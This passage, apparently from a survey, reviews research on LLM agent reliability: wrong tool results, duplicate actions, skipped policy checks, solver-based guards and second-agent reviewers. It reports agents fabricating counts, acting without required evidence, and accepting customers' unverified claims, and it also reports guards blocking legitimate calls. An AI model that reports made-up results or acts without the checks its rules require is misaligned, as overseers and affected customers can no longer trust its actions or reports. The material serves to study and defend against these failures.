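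A row count from the same query can't reveal an ignored filter, because the count and the rows are both wrong. Dip and colleagues use an identity that any correct database should satisfy. If N is the number of records that match a condition, then

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose a customer made 1,000 payments, 120 of them above $10,000. A working service returns 120 for the large payments, 880 for the others and 1,000 for all payments, so the first two counts add up to the third. If the service ignores the filter on the amount, all three queries return 1,000, and the first two counts no longer add up to the third. The check works even if nobody knows that the right answer is 120.

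This check can't detect consistent errors, such as a service leaving the same payments out of every answer. It can also fail when the service is working correctly if some payments have no recorded amount, because they may match neither the condition nor its opposite.

### What the harness should do with a failed check

Dip and colleagues then gave seven open models a catalogue whose API returned wrong counts. This test was harder than RetryRealistic in one respect, because the agents could see only the count, not the records. The agents reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulted runs.

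Telling the agents about the fault helped little. When the harness ran the identity check and attached a warning to the result, 70.1% of runs still ended in a wrong count. When the agents were also allowed to answer that the count "cannot be determined", the rate of wrong counts fell to 18.2%, though it ranged from zero to 59% across models. Allowing that answer without the check had almost no effect.

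The harness worked much better when it decided itself which counts to accept. It accepted only counts that passed the check, and removed a count from the result after two failures. Wrong answers fell to 1.7%, and accuracy on tasks without faults stayed the same. But the agents now usually gave no answer under a fault, and the share of correct answers in those runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. In a compliance department, people would have to handle the unanswered cases, so the method is practical only if faults are rare.

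The 1.7% also covers only faults that the identity can detect. When the researchers ran the harness without a model on six new kinds of fault, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%.

Panthi and Abdelfattah had more success with warnings. Their software checked tool results against rules it had learned from earlier, correct results, such as that a price must be positive. When a result broke a rule, the software attached a warning and a list of other tools that could do the same job. Completion on the ToolMaze benchmark, introduced in *When Tools Fail* (2026), rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The gain disappeared without the list of tools, so a warning seems most useful when the agent has another tool to try.

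Rules that check whether values are plausible would not catch a shortened list of payments, because every row in it is valid. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested their rules on faults modelled on real incidents. The rules flagged only about 46% of these faults. They caught 83% of the violations in structured values but 22% of the corruptions inside plausible text.

None of the four agents in RetryRealistic was among the strongest models of late 2026, so its fabrication rates may be too high for newer systems. However, Dip and colleagues also tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. These reported a wrong count in 59 to 89% of faulted runs without protection, and in 0 to 1.4% when the harness withheld failed counts. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest unprotected rate and was also the most accurate of the three when the tools worked. Outsiders can't check these runs because they took place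 on a company's internal platform whose logs are not released. The results also don't show how often these models would accept truncated rows, but they give little reason to expect that a stronger model will notice a well-formed wrong result.

### Actions that succeed but look like failures

Repeating a query is usually harmless, but repeating an action can duplicate its effects. Suppose an agent sends a regulator a report on a suspicious payment. The regulator's server accepts the report, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets a timeout and files the same report again. The trace shows one failure and one success, so a reader would conclude that the regulator has only one report.

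*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) examines errors of this kind. An action is atomic if it either happens completely or not at all and the response correctly shows which. A lost confirmation breaks this condition, as do three other situations. A new record may take a while to become visible, so an agent that looks for it immediately finds nothing. The server may carry out only part of the action but report success. Another user may change the record between the agent's last look and its update.

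The paper's remedy is verify-before-retry. After an unclear response, the harness waits and then checks whether the intended result exists. For the filing, it would search the regulator's records for the report:

- If the report is there, the harness treats the filing as complete and doesn't retry.
- If the report is definitely absent, the harness files it again.
- If the answer is unclear, perhaps because the records update slowly, the harness waits and checks again.

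The check has to cover the record's contents as well as its existence. If a report reached the regulator without its attachments, the record exists but the filing is incomplete.

Idempotency keys protect against the remaining risk that the first attempt succeeded but isn't visible yet. The harness attaches a unique key to the filing and reuses it for every retry. A server that supports such keys records the ones it has processed and ignores any request that repeats one. In the paper, the key is a hash, a short code computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval.

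Such a key works only if it stays the same between attempts. If software recomputes it for each attempt, a retry gets a new key when it falls into the next time interval or when the model has reworded the report. The server would then accept both the original and the retry. It is safer to create the key once, when the case first requires a filing, and store it with the case.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, a call had a 35% chance of a timeout after the action had gone through and a 25% chance of delayed visibility. The researchers ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for 300 runs in total. The table gives the share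 of runs in which the agent repeated an action:

| Task | Fault level | Retry without checking | Verify before retry | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.050 |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.062 |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.004 |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.016 |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

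The paper claims a significant reduction in every setting, but the p-values for the customer task at the low and medium levels are slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison also favours the new method, because the prompt told the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. An agent without those instructions might have checked on its own, so the study measures the harm of blind retries but not how often agents make them.

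The success rates don't show much of this harm. At the highest fault level, the agent that retried blindly completed the customer task in 64% of runs and duplicated an action in 72%, so at least 36% of its runs counted as successes despite a duplicate. With verification, every run succeeded, but 20% still contained a duplicate. A firm testing a filing agent should count the filings that reach the regulator as well as the cases that end correctly.

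Duplicates remained at the medium and high levels even with verification and keys. The paper doesn't establish the cause, but Mansoor and colleagues note that a check that reads outdated records can't prevent a duplicate.

A separate experiment on the customer task compared the full method with a version that checked but never retried. The version without retries succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for the full method and 58% and 42% for blind retries. The difference between the two checking versions may be due to chance, but the results suggest that most of the benefit comes from the check.

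For a regulatory filing, a firm could therefore let the agent check whether the report was filed but not retry the filing. After a real failure, the report would remain unfiled, so a person would have to take over whenever the check did not find it.

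## Required checks that agents skip, and rules enforced by a solver

An agent can skip a required check even when every tool works. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation and says she made it this morning. The airline refunds reservations cancelled within 24 hours of booking. The agent could look up the booking time with one call, but it takes her word and cancels. She is telling the truth, so the cancellation is within the rules.

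Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Near-Miss* to introduce the near-miss, a run in which the agent skipped a check that the rules required but still reached the right outcome. They looked for near-misses in τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which a language model plays the customer. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the agent gets a written policy, tools that only read data and tools that change it. It has to refuse some requests and carry out others.

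### Why the final outcome hides a skipped check

τ²-bench uses outcome scoring. After each run, it compares the final database and the agent's messages to the customer with the expected ones. Looking up a booking time changes nothing in the database, so a cancellation with the lookup and one without it get the same score. Process scoring instead examines the trace to see whether the agent took the required steps.

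A skipped check does no harm in a test where the customers tell the truth. Suppose a deployed agent handles 1,000 cancellations and skips the date check in 120 of them. If 5% of those customers booked more than 24 hours ago, the agent will wrongly cancel six reservations. Rabinovich and colleagues give a similar example from a clinic, where a patient mentions being a Gold member while making an appointment. Nearly all the agents calculated the price without looking up the membership, so anyone could have gotten the discount by claiming to be a member.

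In compliance work, the check is itself required. A bank has to verify a new customer's identity from independent documents. If it opens an account on the customer's word, it has broken the rule even if he gave his real name. An agent that never looks up who owns Corran Holdings has also skipped a required check. If the owner is not under sanctions, the agent's conclusion about Halden is correct, but the bank has no evidence to show an inspector.

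### Finding near-misses in a trace

Rabinovich and colleagues built their detector on ToolGuard, an earlier system by several of the same researchers. ToolGuard uses a language model to turn a written policy into short programs called guards, one for each tool that changes data. The guard for cancellations fetches the reservation and compares its booking time with the clock. A guard normally runs before the agent's call and can block it. The detector runs it on a finished trace:

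1. It finds a call that changed data, such as the cancellation of reservation 123.
2. It runs the guard for that call with the same arguments.
3. When the guard requests a lookup, the detector searches the earlier part of the trace for the same lookup, or for another that returned the same information.
4. If it finds neither and the run had the right outcome, it reports a near-miss.

The third step allows for different routes to the same fact. An agent may learn the booking time from a list of all the customer's reservations, for example. If G(a) is the set of lookups in the guard for action a, and E(r) is the set of lookups that can replace r, then

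a is adequately informed ⇔ for every r in G(a), some r′ in E(r) comes before a in the trace.

This definition requires the lookup to appear in the trace, but doesn't require the agent to have used the result. It also leaves out rules that don't involve a lookup, such as a requirement to ask the customer to confirm.

The researchers tried two ways of searching the traces: having a language model read each one, and having it write a single program to search them all. To measure the errors, one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, 200 from each of two agents, and found near-misses in 7% of them. The ranges below cover the two agents.

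| Search method | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program written by a model | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Program written by a model | GPT-5.1-Codex | 35–41% | 100% |
| Model reads the trace | GPT-5.1-Codex | 100% | 71–100% |
| Model reads the trace | Claude Sonnet 4 | 74–78% | 78–100% |

More than half of the near-misses reported by GPT-5.1-Codex's program were false alarms, because the program missed lookups that were in the trace. The rest of the study used Claude Sonnet 4's program. Its perfect score is based on only about 28 near-misses, in the same runs used to choose it. Finding 28 out of 28 is compatible with a true recall of about 90%. The detector also depends on the guards, so if a guard omits a rule, the detector can't flag an agent for skipping it.

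### Rates for six models

Each model attempted the corrected benchmark's 50 airline tasks four times. The near-miss counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Failed runs | Runs that changed data | Near-misses | Near-misses per run that changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 48.0% | 98 | 17 | 17% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 27.0% | 97 | 14 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 85 | 12 | 14% |
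| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.5% | 116 | 14 | 12% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 39.9% | 93 | 8 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 61.1% | 144 | 12 | 8% |

The last column makes Qwen look better than it should. Qwen changed data in 144 runs, but only about 78 of its 200 runs succeeded, so many of the 144 had failed and could not count as near-misses. As a share of all successful runs, Qwen's near-miss rate is about 15%, close to GPT-5-chat's 16%.

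The agents most often skipped a check when they changed a customer's flights. The policy requires the new flight to have the status "available", but they frequently did not look this up. The researchers had added the status lookup to the benchmark because the original tools lacked it. The agents also charged or refunded the payment method in the old reservation without checking that it was still valid.

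Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a model broke the policy outright and how often it had a near-miss, so a firm can't infer a model's near-miss rate from its violation rate.

### Newer models also act before they have the evidence

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) measured near-misses per call instead of per run. In airline tasks that required a change, GPT 5.4 skipped a required lookup before 34% of the changes it made, compared with 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

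*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) tested stronger models on synthetic tasks from six fields, including legal and financial work. In 131 of the tasks, the agent had to establish certain facts before taking one action, such as refunding a duplicate charge. A program checked whether each fact had appeared in the trace before the action. Agents acted too early in 37 to 67% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and its harness. The rate was 39% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

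Once the agents had all the evidence, they nearly always took the right action, so they seldom failed for lack of understanding. Lin and colleagues also gave three of the systems the same cases as questions, asking only whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. Each system answered at least 95% of the questions correctly, but completed at most 52% of the cases when it had to gather the evidence and act on it. Asking an agent about the rules therefore doesn't reliably show whether it will follow them.

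Some process scores make agents look worse than this, but a process score is useful to a compliance department only if it separates mandatory checks from rules of style. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found a violation in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had a perfect score on τ²-bench. But 449 of the 723 violations recorded for this model were cases where it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. For a compliance department, the seven times that o4-mini changed an account without authenticating the customer are more serious. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports hidden violations in 27 to 78% of successful runs on the original τ-bench. That count includes misleading statements to customers, and the judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents tested.

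### One rule as a formula

A detector finds a near-miss after the agent has acted. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) describes a way to stop the agent before it acts. The method translates the policy's rules on tool use into logical constraints and gives them to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all be true at once.

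A domain expert prepares the constraints, along with a list of the variables that need a value before each tool may run. During a conversation, the system then works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the software intercepts it.
2. A language model reads the conversation and the call's arguments and fills in the variables.
3. The software adds these values to the constraints, together with the statement that the call is allowed.
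4. If everything can be true at once, the call runs. If there is a contradiction, the software blocks the call and tells the agent which constraints conflict.

The agent can revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the customer.

Take the rule that cancelling requires a looked-up booking time less than 24 hours old. Let A mean that the cancellation is allowed and L that a lookup returned the booking time of this reservation. If b is the booking time and t the current time, both in hours, the rule is

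A ↔ L ∧ (0 ≤ t − b < 24).

The double arrow means that the two sides are either both true or both false. (The airline also accepts other grounds, such as travel insurance, which would each add an "or" to the right-hand side.)

Suppose it is 3 p.m. on 10 May. In one case, the lookup shows that the customer booked at 9 a.m. the same day. L is true and t − b is 6, so the right-hand side is true and A can be true as well. The solver finds no contradiction, and the cancellation goes through.

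In another case, the lookup shows a booking at 9 a.m. on 7 May. Then t − b is 78, so the right-hand side is false and A must be false. This contradicts the statement that the call is allowed, and the software blocks the call.

If the agent never looked up the booking time, L is false, so A must be false too, whatever the customer said. The agent has to do the lookup before it can cancel. The rule therefore prevents the near-miss as well as the wrongful cancellation.

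L has to come from the history of the run, because the cancellation call is the same with and without a lookup. Kang and colleagues prove more generally that if the same call is permitted after one history and forbidden after another, a guard that checks only the call will be wrong in one of the two cases. In tests built around violations of this kind, *LatentRiskBench* (2026) reports a detection rate of 0.09 when the auditor had only the final action and 0.96 when it could use the accumulated state of the workflow.

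### The effect on compliance and completed tasks

Winston and colleagues tested the solver on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, which come with 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and GPT-4o filled in the variables. They ran each task four times with the solver and four times without.

The solver reduced the share of invalid calls, among the agent's calls that changed data, from about half to 29%. The paper doesn't break down that 29%. Some of these calls may have come from wrong rules or values. Others may have satisfied every rule and still been wrong, for example because the agent changed the wrong flight.

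The agent also made fewer correct changes with the solver, so some of the gain came with a loss of legitimate actions. The overall success rate was slightly higher, but with 50 tasks the difference could easily be due to chance. The results became more consistent. The benchmark's pass^k measure is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k attempts. From k = 1 to k = 4, it fell by 26% with the solver and by 40% without it. If both versions had started at 50%, they would have ended at 37% with the solver and 30% without it.

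Guards can reduce task completion more when the agent is stronger. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which uses ordinary code instead of a solver, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without guards, the agent succeeded in all four attempts on 13 of the 26 airline tasks that required a change. With guards, it did so on only five, because the guards blocked many legitimate calls. It correctly handled all 24 tasks that required a refusal, up from 23 without guards. GPT 5.4 benefited from the same guards. Its correct refusals rose from 18 to 21, and it still completed five of the tasks that required a change.

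*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports a better trade-off with a guard that checks calls against a policy written in Lean, a language whose programs can carry machine-checked proofs. Without the guard, agents built on five small and medium-sized Qwen models executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbade. With it, they executed none, and when the guard explained each refusal, task success did not change significantly. But the study counted a call as forbidden only if the Lean policy forbade it, so the result doesn't show that the policy matches the airline's written rules.

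### Mistranslated rules

When Winston and colleagues asked a language model to translate the policy directly into constraints, the result was full of syntax errors. After they fed the errors back, the model produced 50 to 60 lines that ran but omitted many rules. An automated-reasoning tool from AWS then produced about 600 lines, which covered around 95% of the policy according to a language model acting as judge.

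Even this version let forbidden cancellations through. It contained the rule

(t − b < 24) → A,

which says that a recent booking may be cancelled but nothing about older ones. For the booking that is 78 hours old, the left-hand side is false, so the solver is free to make A true. It finds no contradiction and permits the call. A human reader of "you may cancel within 24 hours" understands that later cancellations are forbidden, but a solver needs this in writing.

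The researchers responded by having people review and correct the constraints, and they recommend that experts inspect the formal policy. They also ran the benchmark to find loose rules and then repaired them. The reported results therefore come from rules adjusted to this benchmark, and a newly translated policy might do worse.

Changing the question put to the solver would also help. Winston and colleagues check whether the cancellation *could* be allowed. A stricter system would check whether it *must* be allowed, by adding the statement that A is false and letting the call through only if this causes a contradiction. With the loose rule and the old booking, there is no contradiction, so the stricter system refuses. It also refuses if the language model leaves the booking time blank, whereas under the original question the solver can choose any time that fits. The stricter system will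 refuse some legitimate requests if the translation omits a ground for cancelling, but customers will complain about those refusals.

A compliance officer can test a rule without reading its formal logic. She writes down cases with known answers, such as a booking 23 hours and 59 minutes old, one exactly 24 hours old and one with no lookup, and someone runs them through the solver. The loose rule above would give the wrong answer for the second and third.

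*interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a specification from the policy, then a program with a proof that it meets the specification. The proof doesn't show that the specification matches the policy, which the model may have misread. *MANTRA* (2026) compares two formal versions of the same procedure, a model of the workflow and a list of compliance checks, and uses the solver Z3 to search for a sequence of tool calls on which they disagree. Any disagreement means that at least one version is wrong, but the solver can't detect a misreading that both share.

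### Terms that resist a formula

Some rules have no single correct translation into a formula. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that seven of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks depend on a point that the policy omits or leaves ambiguous. For example, the policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows the customer to upgrade to a higher cabin, where changes are permitted. It doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade in order to change the flight. Whoever writes the formula has to choose whether the restriction applies to the original ticket or the current one, and the solver then enforces that choice in every case.

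Ambiguous policy wording also makes outcome scores unreliable. In one task, the policy allows compensation after "changing or cancelling" a reservation. Agents thought they had to change or cancel the reservation first, but the benchmark's expected answer did not require that. All 12 runs by three models failed, even though Cao considers both readings defensible.

Cao recommends clarifying the policy before anyone writes the correct answers. The developers of τ³-bench, the benchmark's next version, instead corrected individual tasks, and ended up allowing the upgrade trick in one task and refusing it in another under the same clause. A firm that translates its policy for a solver has to find and settle such ambiguities, which is useful even if the solver never blocks a call.

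Words such as "reasonable" are harder to clarify. The standard for customer checks requires "reliable, independent" sources, and no formula can determine whether a document is reliable. A firm could replace the word with a fixed list that accepts the company register and rejects the customer's own website. The solver could enforce that list, but would then reject sound evidence that nobody had thought to include.

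Sharma and colleagues suggest separating rules that a program can check from those that need judgement. The solver can still enforce the procedure around a judgement. Let O mean that the bank may open the account, R that an authorised reviewer has recorded a decision on the evidence, and S that she found it sufficient. The rule

O → R ∧ S

leaves the meaning of "reliable" to her and prevents the agent from opening the account before she has decided. Winston and colleagues similarly encode only the rules that govern tool calls and leave other instructions, such as how to respond to customers, in the prompt.

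### Values that the customer merely asserted

In Winston and colleagues' system, a language model fills in the variables from the conversation, including the customer's own statements. If a customer wrongly says she booked this morning, the model may enter 9 a.m. as the booking time and mark it as looked up. Every constraint is then satisfied, and the solver approves a cancellation it was supposed to stop. Verifying the rules more thoroughly would not help. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that VeriGuard, a system that proves its policy code correct in advance, also relies on a language model to supply the values at each check.

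Agents do reject some of these claims. Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases, and the three agents they tested still took the action in 20 to 23 cases. When the requester added that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted in only six to ten. Kang and colleagues had customers falsely claim that a supervisor had approved a forbidden request. GPT 5.4 refused in 18 of 24 tasks, as often as it did without the claim. The agents in the clinic example, by contrast, accepted the Gold membership without looking it up. It may be easier for an agent to resist a claim that tries to replace a missing check than to question a detail mentioned in passing.

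Kang and colleagues instruct their checking model to trust only values confirmed by tool results. The instruction is easy to add, but it works only if the model follows it. ToolGuard's cancellation guard avoids this problem by fetching the booking time itself. In Kang and colleagues' tests, ToolGuard made seven to ten extra lookups per run on tasks that required a change, which did not appear in the agent's trace. A compliance department would have to log these lookups, or its records would show cancellations without a check.

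Lin and colleagues' evaluation software keeps an evidence ledger that records the source of each fact and the person or item it describes. If an agent reads $49.99 on one charge, this doesn't count as evidence for another charge, even if the amounts are equal. The harness could use such a ledger to set L and b in the cancellation rule. It would mark L as true only if the trace contained a lookup of the same reservation, and copy b directly from the result. An outdated lookup, like any faulty tool result, could still lead the solver to permit a wrong action.

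Not every value can come from a database. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. If the rule is that the customer must confirm the cancellation, her own message is the right evidence. The list of variables for each tool should therefore also state which source counts for each one:

| Variable | Source that counts |
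|---|---|
| Booking time | A lookup of the same reservation |
| Customer's confirmation | Her message after the agent described the cancellation |
| Sufficiency of the evidence | A decision recorded by an authorised reviewer |

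## Using a second agent as reviewer

A solver can only enforce rules that someone has written as formulas. For other judgements, developers often add a second agent to review the first agent's conclusions before they take effect. The reviewer may be a different language model or the same model with a new prompt. Some reviewers only comment and leave the first agent to revise its answer, while others can replace the answer. Both kinds of review can correct a wrong conclusion, but they can also introduce an error into a correct one.

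### Criticism with and without tools

In an early version of the pattern, *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model criticised its own answers with the help of tools. It answered a question, searched Google for evidence about its answer, wrote a critique and revised the answer, for up to three rounds. On AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions, this raised ChatGPT's share of exactly correct answers from 51.8% to 62.0%. The share reached only 55.2% when the model wrote the evidence itself instead of searching, and an older OpenAI model did slightly worse with self-written evidence than with no review. Tools made less difference in school mathematics, where ChatGPT's score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with a code interpreter and to 77.0% without one.

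In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review their own answers without outside feedback. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in those questions often looked relevant, and the request to find problems may have pushed GPT-3.5 to switch answers. Some earlier papers that reported gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

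Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which three copies of a model criticise each other's answers. After two rounds, which took nine responses in total, the copies were right 83.0% of the time, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine separate answers.

Later work has narrowed the conclusion that models can't correct themselves. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without outside feedback and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled results across models. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model must find values that make a formula true, a task where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's score on these puzzles rose from 35% to 65%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of them. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude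 Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. The baseline was a single answer, so some of the gains may come from having a second attempt.

A second agent can lose its value as a reviewer when answers are harder to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that a Claude Haiku verifier rarely accepted false answers unchanged on one set of science questions, but accepted them at least as often as true ones on a harder set. In compliance work, a model may therefore be good at checking whether every owner appears in the sanctions search but poor at judging whether a document is reliable.

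A model can also fail to correct an error in its own output but correct the same error when it appears to come from someone else. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research by Tsui that found an average rate of 64.5% for this "blind spot" across 14 open models. Starting the review in a fresh session might avoid the problem, but it wouldn't make the check independent.

### When a reviewer does more good than harm

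Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are correct. A reviewer fixes 50% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the correct ones. That adds 10 correct proposals and removes 8, leaving 82. The net gain is only 2, even though the reviewer's rate of fixing is five times its rate of spoiling, because the agent made four times as many correct proposals as wrong ones.

In general, let p be the share of proposals that are correct, c the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer corrects, and g the share of right proposals that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

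(1 − p)c − pg.

Review raises accuracy when this is positive, which means

c / g > p / (1 − p).

With 80% correct proposals, the right-hand side is 4. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of 5, so it helps a little. If the agent improves to 90%, the right-hand side becomes 9. Of every 100 answers, the reviewer then fixes 5 and spoils 9, so accuracy falls to 86%. The reviewer breaks even when the agent's accuracy is c / (c + g), or about 83%.

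A firm that upgrades its agent and keeps the old reviewer can therefore make its results worse. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and points out that it becomes harder to meet as the agent improves. When 95% of proposals are correct, a reviewer that makes more than 1 in 19 right answers wrong can't raise accuracy, even if it corrects every wrong one.

More accurate models may also be worse at correcting their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time corrected only 16.7% of its errors, a smaller share than two less accurate models did. Self-review would therefore raise its accuracy only if it changed fewer than about 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

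A firm can't calculate c and g from overall accuracy before and after review. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. Reitich calculates that it could have spoiled 8 correct answers and fixed none of the 9 wrong ones, spoiled 17 and fixed all 9, or landed somewhere in between. To measure c and g, the firm has to record each answer before and after review.

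The rates also depend on which models work together. Reitich gave one model another's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve the problems again. With solutions from a Mistral model, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its answers and changed 114 from right to wrong. With solutions from Llama 3.2, the Mistral model corrected 263 and changed 10 from right to wrong.

The condition treats all errors as equally serious, which compliance departments can't do. Suppose the ten answers the reviewer fixed were false alarms, while the eight it spoiled were true sanctions matches that it cleared. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 82%, but eight sanctioned customers have been let through. If spoiling an answer costs v times as much as correcting one saves, the reviewer has to meet a stricter condition:

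c / g > v · p / (1 − p).

### An agent that ignores its reviewer

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, counted what happened after a reviewer rejected a model's solution. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini could revise each rejected solution once.

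| Reviewer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 18 of 52 | 41 of 48 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 of 52 | 27 of 48 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 52 | 2 of 48 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini found the most errors in its own work, but it also rejected a third of its correct answers. The model from another developer, gpt-oss-20b, found fewer errors but was almost always right when it rejected an answer. The difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

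Gemini's self-review did little damage only because Gemini usually did not act on it. The review rejected 18 correct answers. In the revision, Gemini left 15 of them unchanged and changed the other three to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, its final score would have been 43, below its score without review. A reviewer that seems harmless when the agent makes the final decision may therefore do serious damage if it can overrule the agent.

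### Three rules for the same review

In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) examined how much power a reviewer should have. In each task, an agent chooses one of seven options under two duties, the first of which takes priority. In one set of tasks, the options are public policies. Seven invented parties each have an ideal policy, and the agent must choose an option close enough to the ideal of one protected party. Among the options that qualify, the best is the one closest to the wishes of all seven parties overall. In the other set, the options are portfolios of public projects. The agent must choose a portfolio that stays within a budget and reaches enough people in a protected group. Among the portfolios that do both, the best is the one with the largest public benefit.

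There were 96 tasks of each type. For each task, Ali showed the reviewer three proposals in separate reviews:

- a correct one, which is the best option that obeys the rule
- a rule-breaking one
- a suboptimal one, which obeys the rule but isn't the best

The reviewer filled in a form stating the proposal's figures, whether the proposal broke the rule, a recommended option (which could be the proposal itself) and that option's figures. Ali then compared what would happen to the proposal under different regimes. With no review, the proposal stands. With broad override, the reviewer's recommendation replaces the proposal as long as software can read the form. With an evidence gate, the recommendation takes effect only if the form proves that the proposal breaks the rule and the replacement obeys it. Code checks the figures on the form against the task data.

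The broad override and the gate used the same completed forms, so any difference between them comes from the reviewer's power, not the quality of its review. Part of the result is also certain in advance, because correct and suboptimal proposals both obey the rule and the gate therefore keeps the reviewer from spoiling correct proposals or improving suboptimal ones. The experiment measures how much harm this restriction prevents and how much benefit it blocks.

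The reviewers were two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. These counts are calculated from the published rates, and each is out of 96:

| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled by broad override | Suboptimal proposals that broad override made optimal | Optimal repairs of rule-breaking proposals that the gate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen | 85 | 2 | 0 |
| Policy | Mistral | 85 | 6 | 0 |
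| Portfolio | Qwen | 57 | 49 | 2 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | 39 | 84 | 0 |

On the policy tasks, both reviewers under broad override replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with worse ones and made few suboptimal proposals optimal. The gate prevented all of these harmful replacements and blocked none of the changes that made a proposal optimal.

On the portfolio tasks, broad override let Mistral find the best option for 84 of the 96 suboptimal proposals. The gate would have discarded all 84 improvements. Whether these improvements outweigh the 39 spoiled proposals depends on how many proposals are correct to begin with, as in the benefit condition. Among proposals that obey the rule, the gate produces more optimal results with Mistral only if more than 68% are already correct. With Qwen, the threshold is 46%.

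The gate looks better if obeying the rule matters more than finding the best option, as it usually does in compliance work. With equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, the share of final portfolios that obeyed the rule was higher with the gate than with broad override, by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral. Broad override did worse because it sometimes replaced a permitted option with a forbidden one.

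### Results with the models' own proposals

Ali wrote the proposals in that experiment to fit the three categories. When the models made their own proposals for the policy tasks, few were correct. Qwen produced 8 correct, 14 rule-breaking and 74 suboptimal proposals, and Mistral produced 4 correct, 3 rule-breaking and 89 suboptimal. Most of the suboptimal proposals came as close as possible to the protected party's ideal, although the rule only required them to be close enough.

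A second call to the same model then reviewed each proposal. The table shows how many of the 96 final choices were optimal:

| Model | No review | Broad override | Evidence gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral | 4 | 6 | 4 |

For Qwen, broad override was worse than no review, because it replaced seven of the eight optimal proposals with worse ones and corrected only two others. The gate corrected one proposal and kept all eight optimal ones. For Mistral, the gate produced as many optimal choices as no review. Broad override produced two more, losing all four of Mistral's optimal proposals but finding the optimal choice in six other tasks. With so few changes, the difference between the gate and broad override for Mistral could be due to chance.

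### Changing the reviewer's instructions

The form always prompted the reviewers for a recommendation, which might have encouraged them to change the proposals. Ali therefore ran another test on 48 of the policy tasks. This time, the reviewer first had to choose whether to retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate the case because it could not verify the comparison.

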